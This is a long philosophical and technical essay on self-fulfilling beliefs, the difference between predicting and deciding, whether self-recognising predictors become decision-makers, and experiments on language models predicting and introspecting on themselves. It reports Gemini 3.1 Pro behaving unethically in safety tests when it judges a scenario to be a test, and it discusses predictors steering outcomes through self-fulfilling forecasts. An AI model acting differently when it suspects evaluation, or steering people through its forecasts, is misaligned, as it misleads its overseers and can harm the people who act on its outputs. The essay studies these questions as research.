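Velleman replies that the belief has evidence as soon as it exists, because a person who believes that the card is red and knows how the box works has excellent evidence that it is red. Fernandes, following Grice, Langton and Setiya, answers that this evidence comes too late. A person needs grounds for a belief while forming it, and at that point there are no grounds for believing that the card is red rather than blue.

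Her own example is Carlo, whose mother buys him whatever he believes Santa will bring. He knows from previous years that his beliefs about presents come true. Carlo would still be thinking wishfully if he simply became convinced that a toy bear was coming, even if he knew about his mother. She adds that Velleman's account allows people to contradict their evidence as well as go beyond it, since the doctor could correctly name the ward when all the evidence pointed to the operating theater.

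Antill traces the disagreement to the difference between aiming to end up with a true belief and aiming to believe what is true. The two aims usually coincide, as when a person looks out of the window to find out whether it is raining. When beliefs are self-fulfilling, any of them would meet the first aim. The second aim gives no guidance, because showing that either belief would be true if held doesn't show which one is true. Antill argues that belief has the second aim, so Velleman's license doesn't follow.

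The believer also can't pick arbitrarily, as a shopper can pick one of two identical tins. Antill argues that a sufficient reason for a belief has to show that the belief is true, and a reason that supports red and blue equally can't show that either belief is true.

Antill's earlier work offers a solution. When a person can control whether something happens by believing that it will, she can settle what will be true by deciding what to make true. She should therefore believe whatever would be best if it were true. This differs from believing something because the belief itself would be pleasant or useful. Bob should be certain that he will land safely because landing safely would be good. His reason is about the landing, and because he has control over the landing, that reason also helps him work out what will happen.

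This is a substantial concession to Velleman, and a plausible one for Bob, although it makes his reasoning look very much like a decision. It is also close to FixDT, in which an agent chooses the fixed point with the best consequences. But it doesn't change the case of the card in the box unless one color would be better than the other.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, would answer Langton by suggesting that people have a default entitlement to rely on their own agency. Until something shows otherwise, a person can go straight from her reasons for taking a walk to a view of the future in which she takes it, without treating her intention as a conclusion from evidence. This seems right about ordinary walks, but it is harder to apply to the mountaineer, who doesn't know whether he can jump that far.

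### Foreseeing an act without intending it

Suppose Nora quit smoking on Monday. She has quit five times before and started again within a week each time, so she expects to smoke at a party on Friday. She hasn't decided to smoke, but her expectation could easily cause the relapse, since a person who thinks she is bound to fail may stop trying.

Under Velleman's definition, a belief is an intention only if a desire for the outcome produced it. Nora's belief comes from her record, so it isn't an intention. It would be one if she believed the same thing because she wanted a cigarette, and knew that believing it would lead her to smoke. Two people could therefore have the same belief with the same effect, but only the one whose belief came from a desire would have decided to act.

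Fernandes thinks this condition leaves a problem for Velleman's account of freedom. Suppose Tamsin's partner predicts that she will go to bed. She trusts the prediction, so she expects to go to bed, and she goes because she expects to, though she would otherwise have stayed up. Her belief is self-fulfilling, and she could have been equally right in expecting to do something else, such as take a bath. She therefore has the same epistemic freedom over a belief she got from someone else's evidence as over a decision. If so, that freedom can't explain why decisions in particular feel free.

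James Joyce and Jenann Ismael (whose oracle displayed its own answers) changed the content of the belief, so that in their version Tamsin's decision is her belief that she decides to go to bed. This belief doesn't have to cause a decision because it is one, much as saying "I promise" is a promise. It must arise while she is deliberating, and Joyce adds that she must expect the decision to cause the act. Fernandes objects that Tamsin could form this belief, too, just by trusting her partner's prediction.

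Hieronymi distinguishes predicting an act from deciding on it by the question a person answers. Nora can ask whether she will smoke, as a friend could ask about her, and her past relapses help answer that question. She can also ask whether to smoke, but only considerations for or against smoking, such as the taste or the damage to her lungs, bear on that question. However certain she is about whether she will smoke, she still has to answer the question of whether to smoke before she smokes intentionally.

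The two questions do affect each other. White (2020), in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, imagines a man who wants to phone his mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel if he does. It may be better for him not to call. White also considers the objection that not calling would be evasive, since the man could call and be kind.

Another of White's examples, which Hieronymi discusses, shows when such reasoning goes wrong. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal a friend's secret sooner or later. In one version, he tells it now because he will tell it anyway and might as well impress people. In the other, he tells it now because he would otherwise let it slip when it would do much more harm. His forecast is the same in both, but he uses his weakness as an opportunity only in the first. Nora could likewise use her forecast as a reason to skip the party or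 as an excuse to buy a pack on the way.

### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn held that people can't properly assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between. Levi put this as "deliberation crowds out prediction." On their view, while Bob is deciding whether to jump, he can't properly assign a probability to jumping. He can still assign one to landing safely if he jumps, because that is an outcome of his choice rather than one of his options.

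One argument uses bets, which many theorists use to measure degrees of belief. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, explains that willingness to bet on one's own choice depends on the net gain rather than the odds. Suppose Mia is choosing a drink and values coffee $1 more than tea. Someone offers her two bets on her choosing tea:

| Price of bet | Payment if she has tea | Net gain | Should she take it? | Probability at which the bet breaks even |
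|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9.00 | $11.00 | $2.00 | yes, and drink tea | 82% |
| $0.10 | $0.60 | $0.50 | no, and drink coffee | 17% |

Her bets show only that she would give up coffee for $2 but not for 50 cents. If they showed her probability of choosing tea, the first bet would imply that it was at least 82% and the second that it was at most 17%.

The example shows that bets are a bad measuring tool here, but there may still be something to measure. A thermometer can change the temperature of a thimble of water, but the water had a temperature beforehand. Fernandes makes the same reply to the argument and cites Joyce and Rabinowicz for further support. If Mia has had coffee on 95 of the last 100 mornings, that record is still evidence when she picks up the menu.

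Spohn and Levi also argue that these probabilities would be useless. Mia compares tea with coffee by considering what would follow from each, and the better drink is the same whether her probability of choosing tea is 10% or 90%. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi replied to Rabinowicz that the uselessness of these probabilities was the main point. Neither he nor Spohn thought that having them was contradictory without further assumptions.

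On this reading, the thesis is much weaker, and Joyce could accept much of it. He agreed that beliefs about one's own act don't help justify the act, but argued that they are needed to explain how deliberation causes it. They can also help with other plans. For example, while Mia is still deciding, she might tell a friend that she will probably want milk.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects arguments of both kinds, along with others based on agency and on what he calls vacuity. In a rough version of a vacuity argument, Mia is certain that she will choose the best drink and works out that coffee is best, so she is certain that she won't have tea. If an option she is certain not to take isn't open to her, she has only one option left and nothing to decide. The last step is weak, because tea is still on the menu and she would get it if she asked.

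According to Vavova's commentary, Hájek also finds the thesis's consequences absurd. It seems odd that Mia could be 95% confident on her way to the café that she will order coffee, have no probability for it while she looks at the menu, and have one again when she orders.

Liu and Price defend a narrower form of the thesis. They connect it with transparency, the fact that people usually answer questions about some of their own states of mind by looking at the world. If someone asks Mia whether she believes it is raining, she looks out of the window, not into her own mind. If they ask what she will drink, she thinks about the drinks, and a question that seemed to call for a prediction becomes a question about what to choose. This describes well what usually happens, but Mia could also predict her answer from her old receipts.

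Hieronymi's example of a friend's prediction is harder to reconcile with the thesis. A woman is considering whether to adopt a child. A close friend is sure that she will, and the woman trusts the friend so completely that she becomes sure too. She still hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to see them. As she thinks it over and moves towards adopting, she doesn't need to forget the prediction. If anything, she becomes more impressed by how well her friend knows her.

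Hieronymi argues that deliberation is pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on the decision. A person with a 30% chance of developing an untreatable illness can't sensibly decide whether to develop it, even though the outcome is uncertain. The woman is certain of the adoption, but it is certain only because she will decide on it.

### What makes a forecast a decision

On all these views, a forecast of one's own act can be correct, and even self-fulfilling, without being a decision. The views differ on what else it would need to be one, as Nora's expectation that she will smoke on Friday illustrates.

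| View | What a forecast needs in order to be a decision | Has Nora decided to smoke? |
|---|---|---|
| Anscombe | It doesn't rest on evidence that the act is likely, and if it fails, the mistake is in the act | No. If she doesn't smoke, her forecast was simply wrong |
| Velleman | It brings about the act, a desire for the act produced it, and it represents itself in this way | Only if her wish for a cigarette produced it |
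| Joyce and Ismael | It is a belief that she decides to act, and she forms it while deliberating | Not by expecting to smoke, but perhaps by concluding that she decides to |
| Antill | She controls the outcome by believing in it, and believes in it because it would be good | No. She thinks it would be bad |
| Hieronymi | No forecast is enough. She must settle whether to act, using reasons for and against | Not yet |
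| Levi | No forecast is enough, and both options must remain serious possibilities until she chooses | No, and if she is certain, she can't |

Levi's condition is the only one that certainty alone can violate. The others depend on where the forecast came from or what effect it has. An observer applying them to a person, or to a machine that forecasts its own output, would therefore need to know more than what the forecast was and whether it came true.

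## Whether a predictor that recognises itself becomes a decision-maker

A person who forecasts her own act normally knows the act will be hers, but a predictor might forecast the word a machine is about to print without representing that it is that machine. If it did recognize itself, and also represented that any answer would be correct, forecasting the word could seem no different from deciding which word to print.

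Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) set off a long argument about this question. In the story, the makers of a machine called Predict-O-Matic discuss how it will behave. An intern argues that several predictions might each come true if the machine made them, so it would have to choose among them somehow. An engineer suggests that the machine's answer isn't separate from what it expects to observe. If so, the probability of an observation, given that the machine predicts it, is just the "probability of an event given that event", which is always 1.

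The engineer treats a forecast and the event it predicts as the same event. For a bank run, they are separate. In the earlier example, forecasting that a run was certain made its true probability 94.6%. When a machine names the word it is printing, the engineer is right, because forecasting "red" and printing "red" are the same event. But the engineer would be just as right about "blue", so the remark gives the machine no reason to print either word. Demski later wrote that none of the characters was supposed to have got it right.

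### One more object in the world

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, replied that the machine can't use its answer as a premise, because it doesn't have the answer until it has finished calculating. Maxwell gives the example of a stock analyst who plans to publish a column saying that a company's shares are overvalued and will still be so in a month. The analyst realizes that the column would make investors sell, which would make the forecast wrong, and so looks for a column that would stay true after people read it. That search is an extra procedure. An ordinary predictive model runs once on its data, which don't include its output.

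Maxwell also doubted that the machine would know it was forecasting itself. A learning algorithm looks for patterns in data about itself as it does in any other data, and has no built-in knowledge of its own code. Similarly, people don't understand neuroscience just because they have brains. Maxwell calls such a machine a dualist, after Descartes's separation of the mind from the physical world. Its model of the world might include a metal box that makes accurate predictions, but not the fact that the box is doing this very calculation.

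Maxwell offered a prize for the first clear explanation of how a dualist machine might go wrong, and a commenter called Bunthut won it. In Bunthut's example, the machine has somehow come to believe that the box on its owner's desk always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The owner asks how likely her digital records are to survive for 100 years. Their survival depends on how well she looks after them, which depends on what the box tells her.

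Suppose that a forecast of either 20% or 90% would come true if the machine printed it. If the box shows 20%, she will print everything out and buy paperclips. The machine predicts that the box will show 20%, which makes 20% the accurate answer, so it prints 20%.

This machine never recognizes that it is the box. It compares consequences only because it believes that the box does. Its belief about the box is like the truth-teller, the sentence "This sentence is true", which can consistently be either true or false. If the machine had believed that the box avoided paperclips, it would have printed 90% and been right about both the records and the box. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine which policy the machine follows. That depends on whatever first gave the machine its belief about the box.

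### Whether training would produce self-recognition

Hubinger objected that training would tend to remove the separation between the machine and the box. A model that learns about itself from data needs a description of how it makes predictions, but it already contains the machinery that makes them, so a separate description would be a duplicate. Since training tends to favor simple models, Hubinger expected the model to use the same machinery both to make predictions and to represent how it makes them.

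Maxwell answered that reusing machinery isn't the same as recognizing oneself. Someone can assume that all staplers work alike without concluding that they are all the same stapler. This is a fair point about recognition in the full sense, but reuse would be enough to link the model's forecast of the box to its own answer, because anything that changed one calculation would change the other.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expected a generally intelligent predictor to recognise itself, because a system good at finding patterns should eventually notice that its own processing resembles people's thinking, much as physicists noticed that apples and planets obey the same law. Maxwell thought that prediction and introspection might be independent abilities, and pointed out that some algorithms already outperformed people without showing any introspection.

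Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued that the answer depends on the training data. If developers train the machine on a fixed set of situations and outcomes, its predictions can't affect the outcomes, and Finnveden agreed that it would probably remain a dualist. If they let it make predictions about the world and score it on what happens next, a version that accounts for its own influence should do better. Maxwell considered that reinforcement learning, which the original post wasn't about. Finnveden replied that developers could easily set up such a system while thinking they were doing ordinary supervised learning.

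Finnveden's argument applies best to methods such as reinforcement learning, because ordinary gradient training doesn't, on average, reward a predictor for influencing what it predicts. Even with reinforcement learning, the best-scoring forecast needn't be a fixed point, as the concert example showed.

Kosoy describes a machine that moves towards a self-fulfilling prediction even though it doesn't model any effect of its predictions on events. If it predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time and B happens otherwise, but if it predicts B, then B always happens. In each round, the machine estimates from past rounds how often A happens and predicts A with that probability. When it predicts A with probability p, A happens with probability 0.99p, so only p = 0 is stable. Kosoy concludes that the machine will end up always predicting B.

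It would take a very long time to get there. After n rounds, one more round closes only about 1/n of the gap between p and 0.99p, so on average p shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.01). The machine would need about 10³⁰ times as many rounds as it had already seen to halve p. For any realistic number of rounds, its predictions would depend mostly on the chance results of the first few.

Demski accepted much of Maxwell's account but thought the critical question was whether a system explicitly searches for fixed points. If it does, the search gives it a way to choose which prophecies come true, and someone has to decide how it chooses, even if it chooses at random. A system that doesn't search might still settle on a self-fulfilling answer, or it might keep giving inconsistent answers forever. Treutlein and Hudson showed with their stop-gradient predictors that a system can search for a fixed point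 without ranking the ones it could find.

Demski added that the line is blurry. Suppose a man often asks the machine what he is going to do, and often does what it predicts if he can see how. At first the machine learns his habits. But its predictions make his behavior more regular, and as it learns the new pattern, his behavior becomes more regular still. This process approaches a fixed point, even though neither the man nor the machine is trying to find one. If the machine learns to anticipate the process, it may immediately predict the behavior the process would have ended in.

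### Trusting another forecaster

Maxwell's second post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), argues that a machine can make self-fulfilling forecasts without any model of itself. Its model of the world only needs to include a forecaster whose predictions always seem to come true.

Suppose machine A believes this about machine B, and A predicts the future by drafting a story and revising the implausible parts. In A's first draft, B tells depositors that the chance of a bank run is 30%. The true chance would then be about 25%. This contradicts B's record, so A changes B's forecast to 25%. Further revisions move the forecast towards 10%, as repeated correction did for the newspaper. A first draft of 70% would have led to 90% instead. The first draft therefore determines which of the accurate forecasts A attributes to B.

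Maxwell wasn't certain that this would happen. Changing B's forecast makes one part of the story more plausible but can make another part less plausible, and a search that accepts only improvements might get stuck. A's story can also differ from what happens, because B might publish 90% when A predicts 10%. A's forecast is self-fulfilling only if depositors act on it, or if "B" is A's own output under a description that A doesn't recognise.

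Self-simulation can lead to a fixed point by accident. Maxwell imagines a machine that underestimates its computing power and simulates a weaker copy of itself, which simulates a weaker copy still, until one crashes. The copy simulating the one that crashed works out what would happen with no forecast, and each higher copy works out how the world would react to the forecast made by the copy below it. If the concert had a 40% chance of selling out with no forecast, the copies would forecast 40%, 44%, 46.4% and so on towards 50%.

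Maxwell says each layer takes the machine a step closer to a fixed point. That is true of the concert but not of every response function. In unconstrained self-prediction, every layer would just repeat the number the crash left.

### Models that meet their own text

Language models could also learn to recognize themselves from their own writing. In *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023), Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar imagine a model that learns about the world only by overhearing human conversations. Over time, more of the conversations mention the model, and more of the words are its own. Kulveit and Hadshar ask whether the model might eventually notice, "wait, that's me speaking".

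Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, develop the idea using active inference, a theory from neuroscience that a brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to keep its prediction errors small. It can do this by revising its predictions (perception) or by changing the world so that they come true (action).

Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models already act in this sense. People publish their text, carry out plans they wrote and feed their output into other software. In 2023 the models lacked a quick way to perceive the results, since developers trained a new generation only about once a year. The feedback loop would tighten if developers trained new models on web pages containing the old ones' text, fine-tuned them on conversations with users, or updated them continuously. Successive models would also have to be similar enough for a new one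 to identify with its predecessors.

They expect a tighter loop to make models more self-aware. Someone who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras could use her hair color to work out which figure on the screens is her, but waving a hand would work much better. Similarly, a model could identify its own text by writing something and seeing it come back.

Recognizing its own output can protect a model from the auto-suggestive delusion, which misled the model trained on an expert's stock trades. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give the example of two boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog. A model learns by watching an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Let a be the box that gets opened and θ the box with the prize. When the expert opens a box, the model can infer that the prize is in it:

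P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1.

The sum runs over the two places the prize could be. If the model picks a box itself, without knowing where the prize is, its pick is no evidence of where the prize is. It should therefore replace P(θ | a) with the original P(θ), which is 1/2 for each box:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2.

The notation do(a) marks an action that comes from outside the process the model learned about. Recognizing the choice as its own therefore corrects the model's forecast from certainty to one half, but gives it no reason to open one box rather than the other.

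Kulveit and colleagues' second, more doubtful prediction is that a closed loop will produce a drive to change the world until it matches the model's predictions. To show how this could happen, Kulveit and Hadshar describe a model that finds a very good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, and training on those texts reinforces it in the next model. Kulveit and Hadshar add that none of this requires the model to want anything.

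In that example, people do the selecting, and their choices would have the same effect whether or not any model recognised its own text. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for having made its training text predictable, so something more would be needed for the model to develop a drive of its own.

Active inference also needs an extra assumption to account for wants. As Kulveit and Hadshar note, the theory usually assumes that people have "fixed priors", predictions that they don't revise. For example, someone whose brain keeps predicting a normal body temperature will put on a coat in the cold. Someone whose brain simply revised the prediction would have no reason to put on a coat, even if they knew that the body getting cold was their own.

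### Actions as self-fulfilling beliefs

A more recent post, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026), argues that large language models need self-models to deal with people. In its chess example, a player leaves a piece unprotected and moves quickly so that her opponent won't suspect anything, which requires her to think about how the opponent sees her. Similarly, a model trained to please its users has to represent what they expect of it.

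The post defines a predictor's actions as beliefs that are more likely to be true if the predictor holds them, which is close to Velleman's account of intention. For example, "I grab that glass of water" is an action because I grab the glass whenever I believe I will. A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal, but "The sun will rise" isn't, because it doesn't depend on what I do. "I will freeze" isn't a goal either, because I don't expect it to happen.

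The post acknowledges that its definition of an action is too broad. Believing that I will be hydrated also makes my being hydrated more likely, but only because I drink. An appendix therefore counts as actions only the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that contains everything the predictor has learned about how its beliefs move its body, or whatever else it acts through. This set excludes my belief about hydration because, once we know that I believe I will grab the glass, also knowing that I believe I will be hydrated doesn't help us predict what my hand will do.

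If a machine draws its next word from its own forecast, the definition counts "the next word is red" and "the next word is blue" as actions. This reasonably describes what the machine controls, but it doesn't show that the machine decides between them. Nora's expectation that she would smoke at the party also made her more likely to smoke, and it took effect through her own behaviour, but she hadn't decided to smoke.

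More seriously, the definition of a goal doesn't distinguish a preference from a bias. Suppose a machine prints "red" 90% of the time whatever the consequences, and "red" sends $10 to a flood-relief charity. If the machine knows this, the donation counts as a goal, because it is probable according to the machine's model and depends on the machine's action. If a tester makes "red" send the money to a chess club instead, the machine will keep printing "red", and the definition will count funding the chess club as its goal.

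The post admits that long-term goals are another difficulty. Few Olympic champions expected a medal when they first took up their sport. The post suggests that a long-term goal is a bias toward a belief, strong enough that the person's other beliefs, such as those about diet and training, adjust to fit it. Such a bias looks much like a fixed prior.

The post's main evidence is the behavior of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in safety tests. When Gemini reasons that a scenario is a test, it still behaves unethically about 25% of the time. It does so more often if it thinks the scenario is a puzzle or a simulation than if it suspects a trap. The post infers that Gemini has no stable preferences and continues whichever story seems most coherent, so that "it's just prediction all the way down". But the results also fit a model with a simple preference. A model that wanted to avoid hurting anyone could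 behave badly in a simulation because it believed that nobody there was real.

### From recognizing oneself to choosing

Byrnes proposed a clearer criterion. A system is goal-seeking if it picks its outputs partly for the effects its own model predicts. The goal can be as modest as answering the question. A system that predicted the effects of its answer but did not use the prediction would not be goal-seeking.

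A machine could get from recognizing itself to choosing by consequences in four steps. In this example, its word again decides where $10 goes.

| Step | What it would mean for the machine |
|---|---|
| Representing itself | It represents that it is the machine about to print the word |
| Knowing that the answer is free | It represents that either word would be correct |
| Comparing consequences | It works out that "red" helps flood relief and "blue" helps a chess club, and ranks the two |
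| Choosing by them | It prints "red" because of the flood relief, and would print "blue" if the recipients changed places |

To know that its answer is free, a predictor must recognize itself and also understand how the question and the output work. If someone asks a model how often it prints "red" in other sessions, the model may recognize that the question is about itself, but its answer is not free because only one is correct. An engineer can know that the machine's answer is free without being the machine. Self-recognition can still supply a missing premise. A model may have learned from its training text that programs draw words from a language model's probabilities, and need only realize that it is the model in question.

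A machine that detects that accuracy doesn't determine which word to print can still follow a default or pick a word at random. To compare consequences, it needs a forecast of what would follow from each word, which a good predictor could probably make, and a way to rank the results. Recognising itself doesn't give it a way to rank them, for example to decide whether flood relief is better than chess.

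A machine that has ranked the consequences need not choose by that ranking. It could describe both donations accurately, note that most people would prefer the first, and then choose at random. The ranking affects the word only if some part of the program connects the two, as FixDT's rule for picking the best fixed point does.

The agents that Meulemans and colleagues designed separate self-prediction from choice in this way. Each agent forecasts its own next action and also what it would observe after each possible action. In the basic design, it ignores the forecast of its own action when it acts and takes the action with the highest expected reward. If its self-model gives a 90% chance that it will turn left, but it expects a reward of 2 on the left and 5 on the right, it turns right. With enough experience, and under the conditions of their convergence theorem, the self-model learns to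 predict what the agent does.

If an engineer removed the reward and the planner and had the agent draw its actions from its self-model, the agent would turn left 90% of the time. Its forecast would be exactly right, as in any case of unconstrained self-prediction. The agent would have the same self-model in both versions, but it would choose actions for their consequences only with the reward and planner in place.

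An agent of this kind treats its own actions as evidence about the world, so it can also reject an action because of what taking it would suggest. It might believe that turning right would be a sign that it lives in a world with low rewards. It would then keep turning left and never discover its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any fixed, deterministic rule of behavior, some set of beliefs makes following that rule look best.

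The predicted effects of an output can influence it even if the predictor does not recognise itself. Byrnes considers a system that searches for the single most probable way for a text to continue. Suppose one opening has a 90% chance but leads to 500 equally likely continuations, while another has a 10% chance and leads to only one. Each complete text that starts with the first opening has a probability of 0.18%, compared with 10% for the text that starts with the second, so the search picks the second opening because of what follows it. A program that sampled one word at a time would start with the first opening 90% of the time. If the continuation included people's reactions to the opening, the search would favour openings that made people predictable, much as a predictor that maximises its score does.

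Self-recognition might still matter more for a language model than the four steps suggest. People in its training text often weigh consequences once they realize a choice is theirs, so a model that represents a choice as its own could do the same.

A tester could check for this with a variation on the swap test. In half the sessions, the tester would ask the model which word "a machine" is about to print. In the other half, the tester would also tell the model that it is that machine. The printed word would determine which charity gets the money in every session. If swapping the charities changed the answers only in the sessions where the model was told that the word was its own, then recognition would have triggered the choice.

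## Experiments on language models predicting themselves

In most experiments on language models' self-knowledge, researchers ask the model questions whose one correct answer is fixed before it replies. The questions are about another run of the model, an answer it has already given, or something the researchers have done to it, so the model can be wrong. These experiments can test whether a model has information about itself, but not what it does when any answer it gives would be correct. Recent experiments with copies of the same model come closer to testing this.

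### Predicting another run

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about answers they would give in a separate session. In one session, a model might be asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and answer "Togo". In another, the researchers would quote that request and ask what the second letter of its answer would be. The correct reply is "o" whatever the model predicts, because the prediction doesn't affect the answer in the other session.

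The researchers asked about one letter of the answer because a model could reproduce the whole answer without any self-knowledge, just by ignoring the words "Suppose you were asked the following" and continuing the list.

Before any training on their own behavior, the models predicted it about as well as always guessing the most common reply would. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior. GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

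An outside observer could also learn a model's habits from examples, so the researchers trained other models on the same examples. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, which is generally more capable, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it. As the number of examples grew, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at around 35%.

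The trained models could also predict the probabilities of their own outputs, although the training examples gave only each model's most likely answer. For example, a model that responds to a request for an animal with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% should predict "a" as the second letter with a probability of 70%. On one task, training reduced the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7, while training one model to predict another reduced the error only to 21.3. On questions about ethical choices, however, Llama's predictions about itself had larger errors than one model's predictions about another.

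In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of which concerned self-prediction. GPT-4o's predictions partly kept up with the change. Where its behavior had changed, it predicted its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its answer internally and then reads off the letter. This wouldn't cause the endless regress of self-simulation, because the question the model simulates answering is about countries, not a prediction.

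Training a model to predict itself could also make its answers less varied and so easier to predict. The researchers checked for this by choosing test questions on which the answers were equally varied before and after training, and their results held. The trained models still failed on harder tasks. They couldn't reliably predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or detect when a user's opinion had biased their answers. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may not fail in the same way.

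A more serious objection is that the 17-point advantage may only reflect a model's similarity to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes work by Song and colleagues, who found that models are better at predicting models that resemble them. A model resembles itself most, so it should predict itself best even without special access to its own workings. Song and colleagues found no advantage beyond what this similarity would explain. If they are right, a model could do well on Binder's test without representing that the model it is predicting is itself.

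Lindsey also describes an experiment by Laine and colleagues that came closer to a free choice. They asked models to predict which of two rules they would follow when both applied equally well. Each prediction still had a correct answer, because it concerned what the model would do. All the models scored only slightly above chance. So if a model has a hidden preference between equally good options, asking the model may not reveal it.

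### Knowing an answer before giving it

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?* uses two games that don't require a model to describe itself. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question or pass it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. The aim is to maximize the team's correct answers, so the model should keep the questions it is likely to get right.

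Eight of 11 models raised the team's score on multiple-choice reasoning questions, but only two did so on factual questions that required a short written answer. The researchers also compared each decision to answer or delegate with whether the model had got that question right in an earlier test. The best result was 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect self-knowledge. Some of that relationship may come from clues such as the length of the question. Every question had a correct answer that didn't depend on the model's estimate of its own ability.

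The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. Researchers give the model a multiple-choice question that it has answered before. They tell it that its earlier answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one, but they don't show it that answer. The model therefore has to predict what it would have answered and avoid it. In a control version, they tell the model that its earlier answer was lost and ask it to choose again.

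Several models changed their answers more often than in the control. The researchers could examine the probabilities of four models, which switched to the option they had originally ranked second in between 44% and 73% of their switches, so they weren't switching at random. However, two of the four spread their probabilities more widely than in the original test, as they would if they were just making their answers noisier. The researchers concluded that the models had limited success and that most might be compensating for an inability to predict themselves.

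The instruction resembles the device that always prints the opposite of the forecast it is given. A model can follow the instruction only because the answer it must avoid came from an earlier run.

### Detecting changes to internal activity

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and test whether it reports the change. Lindsey recorded a model's activity as it processed a request about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average activity for other words to get a pattern for that concept. He then added the pattern to the model's activity while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

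At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It made no false reports in 100 runs without an injection. Lindsey chose the concept, so the correct answer was fixed in advance. He counted only cases where the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it couldn't have inferred the injection from reading its own reply.

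Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen and Llama. Depending on where they injected the pattern, Qwen detected it in up to 54% of coherent replies but named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect something unusual without identifying it, and then guess.

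They also asked Qwen to "Name a word." Any word would have been correct, but Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97%. The probability fell to 21% for "Say a word" and 2.4% for "Pick a random word." Llama's most likely answer to "Name a word" was "Cloud", at 18%. Because rewording the request can nearly eliminate Qwen's tendency to answer "apple", it looks more like a default than a stable preference, although the choice of word had no consequences in the experiment.

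Some of the apparent self-detection comes from suggestion. At one setting, the injection also led Qwen to report in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands. It detected injected thoughts at a higher rate, so suggestion doesn't explain the whole result.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to detect injected thoughts to preference training, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. In a model whose developers published a version from each stage of training, the ability appeared only after this stage. Training on good answers alone didn't produce it. The researchers also tested a version of Google's Gemma model that had gone through pretraining only. It reported an injected thought in 42% of runs without an injection, and about as often in runs with one. The models closest to pure predictors therefore couldn't distinguish a change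 in their own activity from an ordinary run.

In another experiment, Lindsey tested whether a model could distinguish its own output from a word he had inserted into its reply. He gave Opus 4.1 a sentence, forced it to respond with the unrelated word "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. If he injected the pattern for "bread" before the forced word, the model was more likely to call the word intentional, and it sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the pattern afterwards didn't have this effect.

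The model apparently checked whether its earlier activity fitted the word. This is a sensible way to recognize its own output, but Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention. A model's report that it chose a word is therefore weak evidence that it did, even when the report depends on its internal activity.

### Recognizing its own text

Studies of whether models recognize their own writing have produced mixed results. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) describes work by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models could, without special training, distinguish their own text from that of people and other models. When the researchers trained models to do this better, those that recognized their own text more accurately also favored it more when rating quality.

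Davidson and colleagues showed models several answers to a question and asked them which one they had written. They found no consistent self-recognition. The models seemed to pick the answer they considered best, regardless of its source. This suggests a problem for all such tests, because a model that judges text by the same standards it uses for writing may often pick its own text without recognizing it.

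Recognizing AI text is also easier than recognizing one's own. GPT-3.5 once attributed its own essay to "an AI writer", which was correct but would be true of an essay by any language model. In all these cases, the text's author was fixed before the model answered, so the model could be wrong.

Training may reward models for recognizing AI text. Web pages now contain a lot of this text, which models must learn to predict during pretraining. A model that works much like the one that wrote the text could use its own way of choosing words as a shortcut. It would first have to recognize when the shortcut applies, so training would favor both recognition and some kind of self-model.

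However, a model's training text can't include the output of the finished model, so its self-model would describe its predecessors, and it might wrongly expect to behave as they did. The Gemma result also gives some reason for doubt, since pretraining alone didn't enable that model to detect changes in its own activity, though recognizing text may require a different ability. Developers could test the argument by training two models on equal amounts of text, one with an earlier model's writing and one without, and comparing how well they predict themselves.

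### Telling a model that it faces itself

Long and Teplica tested whether a model behaves differently when it is told it is playing against itself. In each of 20 rounds, two models received 10 points each and chose how many to put in a shared pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. Each point a model contributed therefore returned only 0.8 points to that model, but both models would earn more if both contributed everything than if neither contributed anything.

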